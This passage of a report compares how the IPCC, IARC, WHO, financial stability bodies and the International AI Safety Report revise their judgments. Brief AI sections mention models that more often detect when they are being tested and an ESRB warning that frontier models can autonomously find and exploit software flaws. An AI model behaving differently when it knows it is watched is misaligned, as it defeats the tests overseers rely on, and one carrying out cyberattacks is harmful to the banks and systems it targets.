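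Forster and Walsh's paper is the fourth in a yearly series that a group of climate scientists began in 2023 to cover the gap between assessments. Valérie Masson-Delmotte and Panmao Zhai, who co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group during the sixth cycle, are co-authors. The series is not an IPCC product, so governments do not approve the text. The latest paper uses data up to the end of 2025. The journal received it on 14 April 2026 and published it on 11 June after peer review.

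Each year scientists recalculate a set of headline figures with the methods the IPCC assessed in its sixth cycle, so readers can see how much has changed since the last edition.

| Indicator | Sixth assessment | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused warming since 1850–1900, ten-year average | 1.07°C (2010–2019) | 1.24°C (2016–2025) |
| Earth's energy imbalance, the extra heat that the planet takes in, in watts per square metre | 0.79 (2006–2018) | 1.12 (2013–2025) |
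| Days of marine heatwave a year | 36 (2007–2016) | 58 (2016–2025) |
| Sea-level rise since 1901 | 202 mm (to 2018) | 230 mm (to 2025) |
| Carbon dioxide that people can still emit with an even chance of staying within 1.5°C | 500 billion tonnes (from 2020) | 130 billion tonnes (from 2026) |

The last row has changed most. Changes to the models and scenarios in the calculation removed about 100 billion tonnes. Six years of emissions, at around 40 billion tonnes a year, account for most of the other 270 billion. Those emissions would have made the IPCC's figure out of date even without new scientific findings.

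"Indicators of Global Climate Change" does not try to match the breadth of an IPCC assessment or consider approaches fundamentally different from those in the sixth cycle. This makes it quicker to produce and keeps its figures comparable with the IPCC's, but it also limits what it can revise. For example, the energy imbalance has grown faster than expected. The paper lists possible explanations, including errors in the observations, changes in clouds and a climate that is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists had thought. If the climate is more sensitive, many of the IPCC's projections would need to change, and only a new assessment could make that judgment with the IPCC's authority.

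The series also depends on outside funding. Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, receives the indicators under a contract with the University of Leeds. Forster and colleagues warn that cuts to satellites, ocean instruments and international coordination now threaten some of the measurements they use.

### How IARC sorts evidence

The current version of IARC's Preamble took effect in January 2019 and was the first amendment in 12 years (IARC, 2019). IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) explains that researchers were running fewer conventional animal tests and more studies of how substances cause cancer.

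The experts who evaluate an agent consider three streams of evidence: cancer in humans, mostly from studies that compare exposed and unexposed people; cancer in experimental animals; and mechanistic evidence about what the agent does inside the body. In the mechanistic evidence, they look for ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation.

IARC working groups rate each stream of evidence separately. Human evidence is "sufficient" if it establishes that the agent causes cancer, and "limited" if a causal link is credible but chance, bias or some other factor could explain the results. The ratings then determine the agent's group.

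| Group | Meaning | Main ways for an agent to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must come from exposed people or human cells or tissues |
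| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | None of the above |

An agent can also enter Group 2A if strong mechanistic evidence shows that it belongs to a class of agents with a member already in Group 1 or 2A.

Under these rules, anyone can check in advance what evidence would change a classification. For example, a solvent placed in Group 2B because it causes tumours in rats and mice would stay there after another rat study, however large. Strong evidence that the solvent damages DNA in human cells would move it to Group 2A. The same kind of evidence from the blood of exposed workers would move it to Group 1, even if nobody had shown that those workers develop more cancers.

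### Which judgments IARC reopens

IARC does not review all its classifications on a schedule. Every five years it invites the public to nominate agents for review, and an advisory group of outside scientists ranks them by priority. The latest group met in March 2024, with 28 members from 22 countries, and considered more than 200 candidates. *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024) lists the agents as high, medium or no priority for 2025–2029.

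An agent can receive priority only if people are currently exposed to it and there is enough evidence to support a new or updated evaluation. For an agent that IARC has already classified, the advisers considered the basis of the current classification and how the new evidence might affect it. A large number of new papers was therefore not enough on its own.

The list gives the advisers' reason for each choice. It has 45 high-priority entries for agents that IARC had previously placed below Group 1. New mechanistic evidence is among the reasons for 39 of them and the only reason for 11. Such studies had less influence on classifications before the 2019 revision, so a change in the rules can make an old judgment worth reopening, just as new data can.

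The advisers also refused some requests, concluding that existing evidence did not appear to support a change for 26 previously classified agents, including night shift work and the weedkiller glyphosate. They did not go through the full evidence as an expert meeting in Lyon would, so this was not a re-evaluation. But the public can see that scientists looked at the question in 2024 and saw no reason to reopen it.

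A high priority does not guarantee an early meeting. The high-priority list has about 120 entries, including agents that IARC has never evaluated, and IARC holds only three evaluation meetings a year. It would have to cover eight entries at each meeting to finish in five years. In 2024, the June meeting covered two agents and the November meeting covered three. Berrington de González and colleagues noted that IARC had not evaluated a pesticide since 2015 or an infectious agent since 2012, leaving 19 high-priority pesticides and ten high-priority infectious agents waiting.

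IARC's list follows a five-year schedule, but the agency can depart from it. The advisers recommended allowing an agent to gain priority at any time if studies of humans, animals or mechanisms produced compelling evidence of an emerging cancer hazard. They did not define "compelling", so IARC's director would have to judge whether a new study qualifies.

### Volume 100

Between October 2008 and October 2009, IARC convened six groups of experts to review all of the more than 100 agents then in Group 1, its most serious category. It published the results as Volume 100 of the Monographs, in six parts covering drugs, infections, metals and dusts, radiation, personal habits, and chemicals.

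Group 1 is the highest category, so these agents could not move up, but the experts could update the list of cancers that each one causes. That list matters to a worker seeking compensation for a particular cancer, or to a health ministry deciding whom to screen. Some of the original evaluations dated from the 1970s and 1980s, when far fewer studies existed. The experts also evaluated some related exposures and placed tanning devices in Group 1.

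The list has since become dated again. All ten Group 1 agents nominated in 2024, among them asbestos, tobacco smoke and formaldehyde, had suggestive evidence for additional types of cancer. The advisers gave all ten high priority but recommended leaving them until the second half of the five-year period. They also thought a systematic appraisal of all 128 agents then in Group 1 was warranted. Such an appraisal would be close to a second Volume 100, and it would compete for meetings with the other agents on the list.

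### Announcing a new classification

A new IARC hazard classification can appear to contradict risk advice from other parts of the WHO. IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), a paper for its Governing Council's May 2026 meeting, sets out how IARC and the rest of the WHO should coordinate.

Before IARC announces which agents it will evaluate, the WHO has three weeks to comment on the proposed list. The WHO can ask IARC to drop an agent that the WHO has recently assessed or is about to assess, if it believes an IARC evaluation would add nothing. For substances in food, IARC must agree on timing with the secretariats of the international committees that assess food additives and pesticide residues. IARC's director makes the final choice. IARC then announces each meeting about 12 months ahead, so even a high-priority re-evaluation normally takes more than a year from the decision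 to the result.

After the meeting, IARC can handle the announcement alone, without actively approaching the press. If it expects wide interest, it issues a press release and follows a timetable with the WHO. IARC sends a draft within seven days of the meeting, and the WHO has five working days to comment. IARC treats silence as agreement. It may brief WHO staff on about day 17, the director signs off the text on day 22, and publication follows on day 24. IARC and the WHO can also make a joint announcement when a hazard finding and a risk assessment are ready together, as they did in July 2023 for the sweetener aspartame.

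The WHO can comment on the press material but not on the scientific summary, which the experts write with IARC's scientific staff and publish in a medical journal. The summary also reports any significant minority opinion. This procedure takes about three weeks and lets the WHO prepare its advice without any control over the verdict.

### Why the two systems differ

The IPCC corrects errors in published reports but leaves updates to the next cycle, while IARC can reopen one judgment without reopening the others. Part of the difference comes from the subject matter. IARC's judgment on talc does not depend on its judgment on petrol, but a new estimate of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide would alter projections of temperature, sea level and the remaining carbon budget, so the IPCC would find it hard to revise one finding without the rest.

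Both approaches leave some judgments unrevised for long periods. The IPCC reviews the literature on the whole subject for each full assessment, so even unfashionable questions get attention. IARC's list includes both recent classifications and some that are decades old, and an agent that nobody nominates for review may stay in its group indefinitely.

Governments also have more power over timing at the IPCC than at IARC. IPCC members must reach consensus on a schedule, and since 2024 a few of them have been able to block one. At IARC the director decides which agents to evaluate and when, after consulting the WHO. Governments find it harder to disown an IPCC summary they have approved line by line, but the consensus rule makes a quick revision almost impossible.

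The IPCC also does not publish a list between assessments of the findings that still hold, comparable to the 26 agents for which IARC's advisers saw no reason for a change. An official checking whether a statement from 2021 is still sound has to consult outside work such as Forster's, which covers about a dozen sets of indicators, while the sixth assessment contains thousands of findings.

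## Written rules at the WHO and financial stability bodies

Doctors can act on a WHO recommendation the day they read it, so an outdated one can harm patients within weeks. Banks can change how much they lend, and to whom, almost as quickly, which changes the risk to the financial system. The WHO and the financial stability bodies therefore have rules that let them change a judgment much sooner than the IPCC or IARC usually can. The WHO can revise one recommendation at a time, while the financial bodies meet often and publish their views before the evidence is complete.

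### Types of WHO guidance

A WHO guideline is any document in which the organisation recommends something for clinical practice or public health policy. The WHO's handbook for staff who write guidelines (WHO, 2014) describes several types, which differ mostly in how much time the authors have. The WHO still lists this edition and has added some chapters since.

| Type | When the WHO uses it | Time to produce | Evidence |
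|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Most topics | 6 months to 2 years | Full systematic review |
| Interim | A new drug or disease, with more data on the way | 6 to 9 months | Full review of incomplete data |
| Rapid advice | An emergency that continues | 1 to 3 months | Shortened review |
| Emergency | The start of an emergency | Hours to weeks | Existing guidelines or expert opinion |

At the start of an outbreak, the WHO may recommend something on expert opinion alone, provided it gives its sources and reasons. If the emergency continues, staff must review that advice against the evidence that has emerged since and issue a rapid advice guideline. The guideline has a date by which it may become invalid, or by which the WHO will update it or turn it into a standard guideline.

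An interim guideline must meet all the usual standards and also include an estimate of when the missing evidence will arrive. For example, a health ministry that learns from one in January that results from a large trial are due in June could wait until then to buy a year's supply of the drug.

The WHO also gathers its existing recommendations on a disease into consolidated guidelines. Staff find these hard to maintain because the recommendations go out of date at different times. Living guidelines, which the 2014 handbook does not list as a type of guideline, avoid this problem.

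### Review-by dates and early updates

Under the WHO's guideline handbook, every guideline should have a "review-by" date, but there is no standard interval. Staff choose the date by considering how fast research on the topic is changing, which questions still have no evidence, and whether people are likely to need new advice. As the date approaches, the responsible department should check whether the recommendations are still current and plan an update if any are not. The handbook does not require a guideline to be withdrawn when its date passes, so old advice can stay in use if the department is short of staff or money.

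Staff can also update a guideline early if new evidence appears. If a trial casts doubt on a recommended malaria drug, for example, they must consider the result together with all the earlier studies in a new or updated systematic review. The WHO's Guidelines Review Committee must approve any resulting change to the recommendation. Staff do not need approval to add the trial to the evidence if the recommendation stays the same, although the committee may still look at a highly controversial topic.

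If the department suspects that a recommendation is no longer valid, it should also make every effort to tell the guideline's users about the doubt and its plans for an update. It can put a notice on the WHO's website, link it to the online copies of the guideline, write to known users directly and publish in journals. Under its error protocol, the IPCC tells readers about accepted errors but has no provision for warning them of growing doubts.

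The Guidelines Review Committee has about 30 members, drawn from every WHO region and from outside the organisation, and meets monthly. It reviews each guideline twice, first as a plan and then as a finished text. It checks whether the authors followed the WHO's methods but does not advise on the technical content. Under the WHO's current internal rules, the chief scientist and a senior official, such as the relevant assistant director-general, must then clear the text.

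### How the WHO rates evidence

The WHO rates the certainty of evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels. "High" means the raters are very confident that the true effect of a treatment lies close to the estimate. "Moderate" and "low" mean they are less confident, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different from it.

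Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, starts at low. Raters can then lower the level for five reasons:

- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- results that conflict with each other
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones in question
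- an imprecise estimate, usually because the studies had few patients
- signs that researchers left some results unpublished

They can also raise the level of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

The raters do this separately for each outcome, such as death or liver damage. The overall rating is normally the lowest one among the outcomes critical to the decision. If strong trials show that a drug prevents deaths but little is known about whether it causes liver damage, which the panel considers critical, the overall rating is low.

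Imprecision matters most when new trials arrive. Suppose three trials with 1,200 hospital patients in total suggest that a drug prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 75 fewer deaths to 15 more. The panel thinks the drug is worth its side effects and price if it prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000. That threshold lies inside the interval, so the panel cannot tell whether the drug is worth using and lowers the rating.

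If the interval does not include the threshold, the panel then calculates how many patients a single trial would need to detect the smallest effect of interest, and lowers the rating if all the trials together have fewer. Wetterslev and colleagues used a similar calculation for the trials of cooling after cardiac arrest.

When deciding how strong to make a recommendation, the WHO considers the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, how much patients value each outcome, and the money and other resources the treatment requires. A strong recommendation applies to nearly all patients, while a conditional one depends on the circumstances.

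A recommendation may need to change even if no new trial has appeared. A drug that was too expensive for most countries may become cheap, or a virus may mutate until the patients in the original trials no longer resemble those doctors now see. The trial evidence then becomes less certain because it applies less directly to current patients.

### One cycle of a living guideline

The WHO's guideline on drugs for COVID-19 has been a living guideline since September 2020. Researchers continually searched for new trials, added them to a living systematic review and combined them in a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. For the March 2021 version, the WHO (2021) drew on 16 trials of the anti-parasite drug ivermectin, with 2,407 patients. It rated the evidence on deaths, hospital admissions and several other outcomes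 as very low certainty, because many of the trials had a risk of bias and few patients had died or become seriously ill. The panel advised against giving ivermectin outside clinical trials.

A new trial does not always lead to a new recommendation. In the example above, the panel has made a conditional recommendation for a drug that seems to prevent 30 deaths per 1,000 patients. If another trial with 100 patients reports a similar result, the interval hardly narrows, and staff can add the trial to the evidence without reopening the recommendation. If a trial with 8,000 patients reports the same benefit, the interval narrows to between 14 and 46 fewer deaths per 1,000. The whole interval is then above the panel's threshold of 10, and the panel may make the recommendation strong. If the large trial finds no benefit, the panel may reverse its recommendation and advise against the drug.

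The decision then goes to the panel. For the COVID-19 guideline, the WHO chose people without conflicts of interest, including clinicians, specialists in research methods and patients, according to *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, an abstract in Cochrane's collection. There were no good data on what patients wanted from treatment, so the organisers polled the panel on which effects they thought patients would consider important. In the fourteenth version, the smallest important benefit the panel used for people with non-severe illness was 15 fewer hospital admissions per 1,000 patients, or 1.5%. Stating the threshold lets readers of a later revision see whether the evidence changed or the panel's view of what counts as an important benefit did.

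After the Guidelines Review Committee approves the text, the WHO publishes a new numbered, dated version that describes what is new at the start. The twelfth version of *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022) contained 19 recommendations. It updated the advice on the antiviral remdesivir, covered combinations of three kinds of drug in severe illness, and modified earlier recommendations on two antibody treatments.

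WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) lists the dates of the 14 versions before its August 2025 edition. The first 13 came out between September 2020 and January 2023, one every ten weeks on average, with gaps ranging from 27 days to 17 weeks. The fourteenth followed ten months later, in November 2023, and the next took another 21 months. The WHO probably slowed down because fewer trials were reporting and fewer patients were severely ill. If so, the slowdown is consistent with the formula for the best interval, which gives longer intervals when a field moves more slowly.

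Versions came ten weeks apart, though a particular trial may have taken longer to be considered because each version covered only some of the drugs. Ten weeks is still much less than the six months to two years that a standard guideline takes. The WHO saved most of that time by keeping its evidence review up to date and its panel in place between revisions.

Frequent versions can also confuse readers. *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published the guideline alongside the WHO through the fourteenth version, according to *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*. A doctor who finds the guideline in the journal must check the WHO's website for later changes.

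### The financial calendar

In finance, regular reports come at short, fixed intervals. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee usually meets four times a year, on dates the Bank announces in advance, according to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee* page. It publishes a summary and record after each meeting, and a longer Financial Stability Report in the second and fourth quarters. Each round begins with a briefing on markets, household and company debt, and the strength of banks, according to the Bank's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. The members then discuss particular risks before holding a formal meeting to agree on decisions.

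Parliament set the minimum standards for this process in the *Financial Services Act 2012*. The Bank must publish the record of a meeting within six weeks. The record must include any decision to take no action and summarize the discussion behind it. This entry serves the same purpose as the workshop chemicals panel's dated paragraph. Every 12 months, the committee must also review each binding order it has given to a regulator and decide whether to revoke it.

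In practice, the Bank works faster than the Act requires. *FPC Record December 2025* (2025) gives 27 March 2026 as the date of a committee meeting and 1 April, five days later, as the date its record would be published. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* (2025) used data up to 24 November and came out on 2 December, eight days after the cut-off. The IPCC took about six months from cut-off to publication for the physical science volume of its sixth assessment. The Bank can be this quick because the committee approves its own report, and no outside experts or governments have to comment on successive drafts.

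The committee tends to describe each judgment by comparing it with the previous one, so readers can see what has changed without comparing the two editions themselves. In July 2026 it found that weak points in share prices, government debt and risky lending remained, and that some had grown since December, according to *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 financial stability report* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

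The International Monetary Fund publishes its Global Financial Stability Report every April and October. Its staff try to measure weaknesses in the same way across countries and over time, and they condense the result into one estimate of how poorly an economy might grow in the worst 5% of cases, given current financial conditions. Because the method stays largely the same, a change in the estimate between April and October mostly reflects a change in the world, though readers don't have to act on it.

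The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reports on vulnerabilities in the global financial system in its annual reports. Between these reports, it gives updates in the press releases that follow in-person meetings of its Plenary, its decision-making body, according to its *Vulnerabilities Assessment* page. A standing committee assesses the vulnerabilities using data from members such as the IMF and the World Bank, and debates how serious each one is. The FSB then monitors and analyses the most serious ones more intensively, and its committees discuss whether they need a policy response. The FSB and the IMF also run joint early warning exercises on less likely but more disruptive scenarios.

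In the FSB's *Financial Stability Surveillance Framework* (2021), members agreed on common terms and a common way to classify weaknesses, so that authorities in different countries can compare their views. According to XBRL International's *Financial Stability Board launches surveillance framework*, they also separate weaknesses that are serious now from those that may become serious in two or three years and those that may do so later. The FSB can therefore move a weakness from the second group to the first as it grows, without having to say that its earlier judgment was wrong.

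### What can interrupt the calendar

The law that governs the Financial Policy Committee makes several exceptions for urgent cases. For example, the committee must normally write a statement of how it plans to use each power to give orders to regulators, but in an urgent case it can use the power first.

The Treasury can also add to the list of measures that the committee may order, normally only after both houses of Parliament approve the addition. If the Treasury thinks the matter cannot wait, the change takes effect at once but lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. The WHO's rule on emergencies also lets people act before the usual checks and requires them to complete the checks afterwards. The British rule is stricter because the change lapses if the checks are not completed.

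The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has the most detailed rules for issuing judgments outside its regular schedule. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) requires its General Board to meet at least four times a year. The chair, who is the president of the European Central Bank, can call an extra meeting at any time, and so can a third of the voting members. If the members identify a significant risk to the financial system, they must issue a warning. They can also issue a recommendation, which must include a timetable for action.

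The voting rules make a confidential warning the easiest measure to adopt. The General Board has 37 voting members, including the heads of the 27 national central banks or other senior officials whom their countries nominate, and at least 25 members have to take part. If exactly 25 do, 13 votes are enough to adopt a confidential warning. Adopting a recommendation or making a warning public takes two-thirds of the votes cast, which would be 17. The board can thus warn on weaker evidence than it needs to ask governments for action.

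Governments and regulators that receive a recommendation must "act or explain", which means they either report what they have done to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of national ministers and the European Commission, or justify doing nothing. Recommendations are not legally binding, and the process can be slow. In June 2026 the ESRB published the results of a compliance check on one part of a recommendation it had adopted in December 2021 (*Summary Compliance report*, 2026). Recipients of a warning have no duty to act or explain, but they can publish a reply if the ESRB has made the warning public.

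Since 2016 the ESRB has published 20 warnings on five occasions, according to its *Warnings* page. Eighteen of them went to individual countries about their housing markets, in 2016, 2019 and 2021. The ESRB published the 2016 group about ten weeks after adopting it and the 2019 group after about twelve, which gave the countries time to reply. It published the two warnings about the whole EU sooner, taking a week for a general warning in September 2022 and 12 days for one on AI and cyberattacks in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how often the board warns in private, because it does not have to publish its warnings.

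### What evidence a warning needs

None of the financial bodies has an equivalent of GRADE. The ESRB must warn about "significant" risks, and the FSB concentrates on "material" ones, but neither term has a numerical threshold or a required type of study. Instead, the rules set out who decides and what the decision-makers must explain. For example, when the Financial Policy Committee gives an order to a regulator, it must publish its reasons, and it must also estimate the costs and benefits unless it thinks an estimate is not reasonably practicable.

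The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) shows how much a body can say on incomplete evidence. The ESRB judged that the most capable models can find software flaws, write code that exploits them and carry out whole attacks by themselves. Experts took days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, and models can do it in minutes or hours. Software companies usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and banks have to test each fix before installing it. If models find many serious flaws at once, banks may have to choose between staying exposed and installing untested fixes.

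This argument combines a capability that models have already demonstrated with what the ESRB knows about how banks maintain their software. The board cited no case in which such a model had attacked a bank. It expected that criminals would probably obtain models as capable as the ones that companies then kept under control, and that attackers would gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. It also committed to reassessing the matter in each of its quarterly risk assessments, so its members could adopt the warning without being certain.

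Financial stability assessors publish early because better evidence may never come. Researchers cannot run trials of financial crises, and each crisis differs from the last. Proof would often arrive only with the crisis itself, when a warning has lost most of its use because banks need time to raise money that can absorb losses. British law reflects this in requiring the Financial Policy Committee to consider how much it could help by disclosing its views on "possible systemic risks", which can include risks that no one has yet shown to be likely.

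Financial bodies also make the task easier by judging weaknesses instead of predicting events. The FSB looks for imbalances building up in the financial system, not for the particular shocks that might start a crisis, according to Central Banking's *FSB relaunches global surveillance framework*. Financial bodies can measure debt and asset prices every quarter, even though nobody can measure next year's shock.

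This approach has two drawbacks. The first is that a public warning can cause some of the harm it describes if investors read it and sell. The ESRB's rules allow confidential warnings, and the Financial Policy Committee can withhold information if it thinks prompt publication would be against the public interest. The second is that assessors rarely find out whether a warning was right. If banks raise more money after a warning and no crisis follows, the warning may have worked or there may never have been a danger. A WHO panel that recommends the wrong drug will probably learn of its mistake from the next large trial, but a financial committee can repeat a mistaken warning for years without evidence that clearly refutes it. The committee therefore has reason to report its uncertainty and to review old warnings on fixed dates, as the ESRB has promised to do for AI.

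### The rules compared

A body can apply strict standards of evidence and still revise quickly. The WHO uses explicit ratings and a separate review committee, and it published a new version of its COVID-19 guideline every ten weeks. The IPCC has no written threshold for new evidence and takes years to revise its assessments. The delay depends more on how much a body has to revise at once, how many people have to agree, and whether the experts are already in place when the evidence arrives than on how strict its standards are.

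| | IPCC | IARC | WHO | Financial bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit revised** | A whole report, or one statement if it was an error | The classification of one agent | One recommendation | The view of the whole system, or one weakness in it |
| **Cadence** | Five to nine years between full assessments | Three meetings a year, from a priority list that advisers renew every five years | A review-by date for each guideline; no fixed interval for living guidelines | FSB yearly; Bank of England and IMF reports twice a year; Bank of England and ESRB meetings quarterly |
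| **Trigger** | A claimed error of fact; none for new evidence | Nomination by the public, or compelling evidence of a new hazard | New evidence that may change a recommendation, or an emergency | A significant risk, or an extra ESRB meeting at the request of the chair or a third of voters |
| **Threshold** | The authors could have avoided the error at the time | Published combinations of human, animal and mechanistic evidence | GRADE certainty, weighed with benefits, harms, values and resources | Members' judgment; two-thirds of votes for the ESRB to publish a warning or adopt a recommendation |
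| **Who approves** | Authors and bureau for errata; governments as well for summaries | The expert group | The expert panel, the review committee and senior staff | The committee or board itself |
| **Typical delay** | Up to eight months or more for a disputed error; years for new evidence | More than a year from choosing an agent to the result | About ten weeks between living versions at the peak; six months to two years for a standard guideline | About a week from data to report at the Bank of England; one to twelve weeks from an ESRB vote to a public warning |
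| **How readers see the change** | A dated erratum on a public list | A journal summary, then a new volume | A numbered and dated version that lists what is new | A comparison with the previous report, or a separate warning |

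## Rules and practice in AI risk assessments

The two international AI assessments come out more often than the IPCC's, partly because fewer people have to agree on them. Scientists decide what goes into both, and governments do not approve the text line by line. But neither body seems to have published revision rules comparable to the IPCC's error protocol or IARC's Preamble, so outsiders have to compare each one's publications to work out how it changes its judgments.

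### Five publications in 21 months

A team led by Yoshua Bengio published the interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, days before an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. It covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. About 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

The first full edition, on 29 January 2025, covered similar topics in more depth, with 96 experts. Many of its sections on particular risks included a short note on what had happened since the interim report, which helped readers of both versions find the changes.

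Writing on the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, left the chapters unchanged and added a note at the front under his own name. He wrote that readers should keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risks were assessed, but that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world.

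The Chair's note did not change any of the report's judgments. It worked like the notice that WHO staff should post when they doubt a recommendation but have not yet reviewed it. Bengio could add it quickly because the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. An IPCC chair could not do the same with a summary that governments had approved.

The team next published in October 2025, when it issued the first of two interim updates, which it calls "Key Updates". In the foreword to *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio wrote that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes sometimes took only weeks. *First Key Update* covers capabilities and then the risks that the team thought needed a fresh assessment because of substantial new evidence. This is the closest the series comes to an evidence threshold,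 and the update does not define "substantial". It also reports that one judgment had barely changed: AI's overall effects on jobs and wages remained limited.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed six weeks later and covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. In an International AI Safety Report press release, Bengio said the team aimed to keep giving decision-makers timely updates before the next full edition, due ahead of a summit in India.

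That edition came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent early drafts to specialists and then a combined draft to the government-nominated panel, a group of senior researchers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the report assesses. The writers decided which comments to accept, so a company could object to a finding but not block it.

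| Publication | Scope | Evidence | Reviewers | How readers learn what changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, January 2025 | General-purpose AI and a broad range of risks | Up to 5 December 2024 | Government-nominated panel, senior researchers, companies, civil society | Notes on developments since the interim report; Chair's note on o3 |
| Key Update, October 2025 | Capabilities and selected risks | Includes results from August 2025 | Government-nominated panel, senior researchers, five other named people | Highlights of developments since January |
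| Key Update, November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | Mainly the previous year | Government-nominated panel, companies, civil society | An account of the past year's developments |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | Published before December 2025 | Specialists, government-nominated panel, senior researchers, companies, civil society | One-page list of developments since the first edition |

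For eight and a half months after the first edition, the Chair's note was the only official sign that its judgments might be out of date. Three publications then appeared within 16 weeks. If AI was advancing at a steady pace, an update around July would have reduced the harm from outdated judgments more than one published ten weeks before a new edition. But the late updates did give officials preparing for the summit in India something recent to read.

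### Changes in the world and changes of judgment

The second edition opens with a list of seven developments since January 2025, including better performance in mathematics and coding, faster adoption, more evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, and models that more often detect when someone is testing them. The list is useful for learning what has happened in AI, but less useful for learning which judgments have changed, because it does not show any earlier judgment beside its replacement.

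Two figures on coding agents show how hard it can be to compare successive assessments. In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time had grown in a year from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Their February figure, for tasks that agents could reliably complete, was about half an hour. The February figure is lower because it requires a higher success rate, but a minister's adviser comparing the two documents could mistake the difference for a fourfold decline in AI's abilities.

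The second edition does not update some of the first edition's judgments. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on frontier risks and complement the work of the UN panel, and they noted the narrower scope in a footnote. An official who relies on the first edition's findings about privacy therefore cannot tell whether the team still stands by them.

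### One judgment followed through its versions

Biological misuse is a useful case for comparison because every version except the Chair's note discusses it specifically, and because the evidence was changing. The question is whether general-purpose AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The wording changed as follows.

| Version | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | There was "no strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI helps malicious actors obtain pathogens more easily than the internet does. |
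| First edition, January 2025 | Recent systems had some ability to give instructions and solve problems in reproducing known weapons. In tests of planning, one system sometimes did better than experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". |
| Key Update, October 2025 | Several leading developers had released their most advanced models with extra safeguards against misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, as a precaution. |
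| Second edition, February 2026 | Advances in AI's scientific abilities had "heightened concerns". Several companies had added safeguards after tests "could not rule out the possibility" that new models could meaningfully help novices. |

The November update was more specific than the October one about the number of companies, putting it at three.

The comparison used in the judgment changed along with the evidence. The 2024 version considered whether AI gives a malicious person more help than the internet does. The January 2025 version compared AI with experts, and the 2026 version considered whether AI could help novices. The later versions also rely more on what companies did. A company may add safeguards because it has found a danger, or as a precaution against something it has not been able to measure, and the October summary called the safeguards precautionary.

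The burden of proof also shifted. The 2024 assessment emphasised that nobody had clearly shown that AI helps, while the 2026 assessment emphasised that nobody could show that it doesn't. The same study could support both statements. Suppose 20 novices plan a laboratory procedure with an AI model and 20 others plan it with only the internet. Six succeed with the model and four without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 points worse to 37 points better. An author could truthfully reassure readers by writing that the study provides no clear evidence of help, or worry them by writing that it cannot rule out a lot of help.

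The evidence got stronger between 2024 and 2026, as the planning tests reported in January 2025 show. But a reader cannot tell how much of the change in wording came from new results and how much from a different view of what to do when results are uncertain. An explicit level of confidence, such as the WHO's GRADE ratings, would separate the two, but the summaries don't give one for this judgment.

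In July 2026, the UN panel wrote that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This is more definite than the February wording about the direction of the effect and just as uncertain about its size. Nobody has published an explanation of how the two statements relate, although Bengio leads both bodies.

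### After the second edition

The team seems to have issued no Key Update in the ten months between the second edition and early December 2026. It may issue some closer to its next edition, as it did in 2025. It has not published its own view of the summer 2026 breach at Hugging Face, although that breach bears on its February judgment about loss of control.

The series also does not seem to have a public procedure for claims of error. A researcher who finds a misquoted study can write to the secretariat, run by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Mila institute in Montreal. There is no published deadline for a reply and no way to appeal, and other readers would not know that she had complained. Under the IPCC's protocol, her claim would be logged, and she would get a written explanation if the authors disagreed.

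An uncorrected mistake is less serious in a yearly report than in an IPCC report, since the next edition may remove it within months. But replacing a mistake without acknowledging it leaves people who have already cited it unaware of the error. It also mixes corrections with changes prompted by new evidence, so nobody can count how often judgments were wrong given the evidence available at the time.

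### The UN panel

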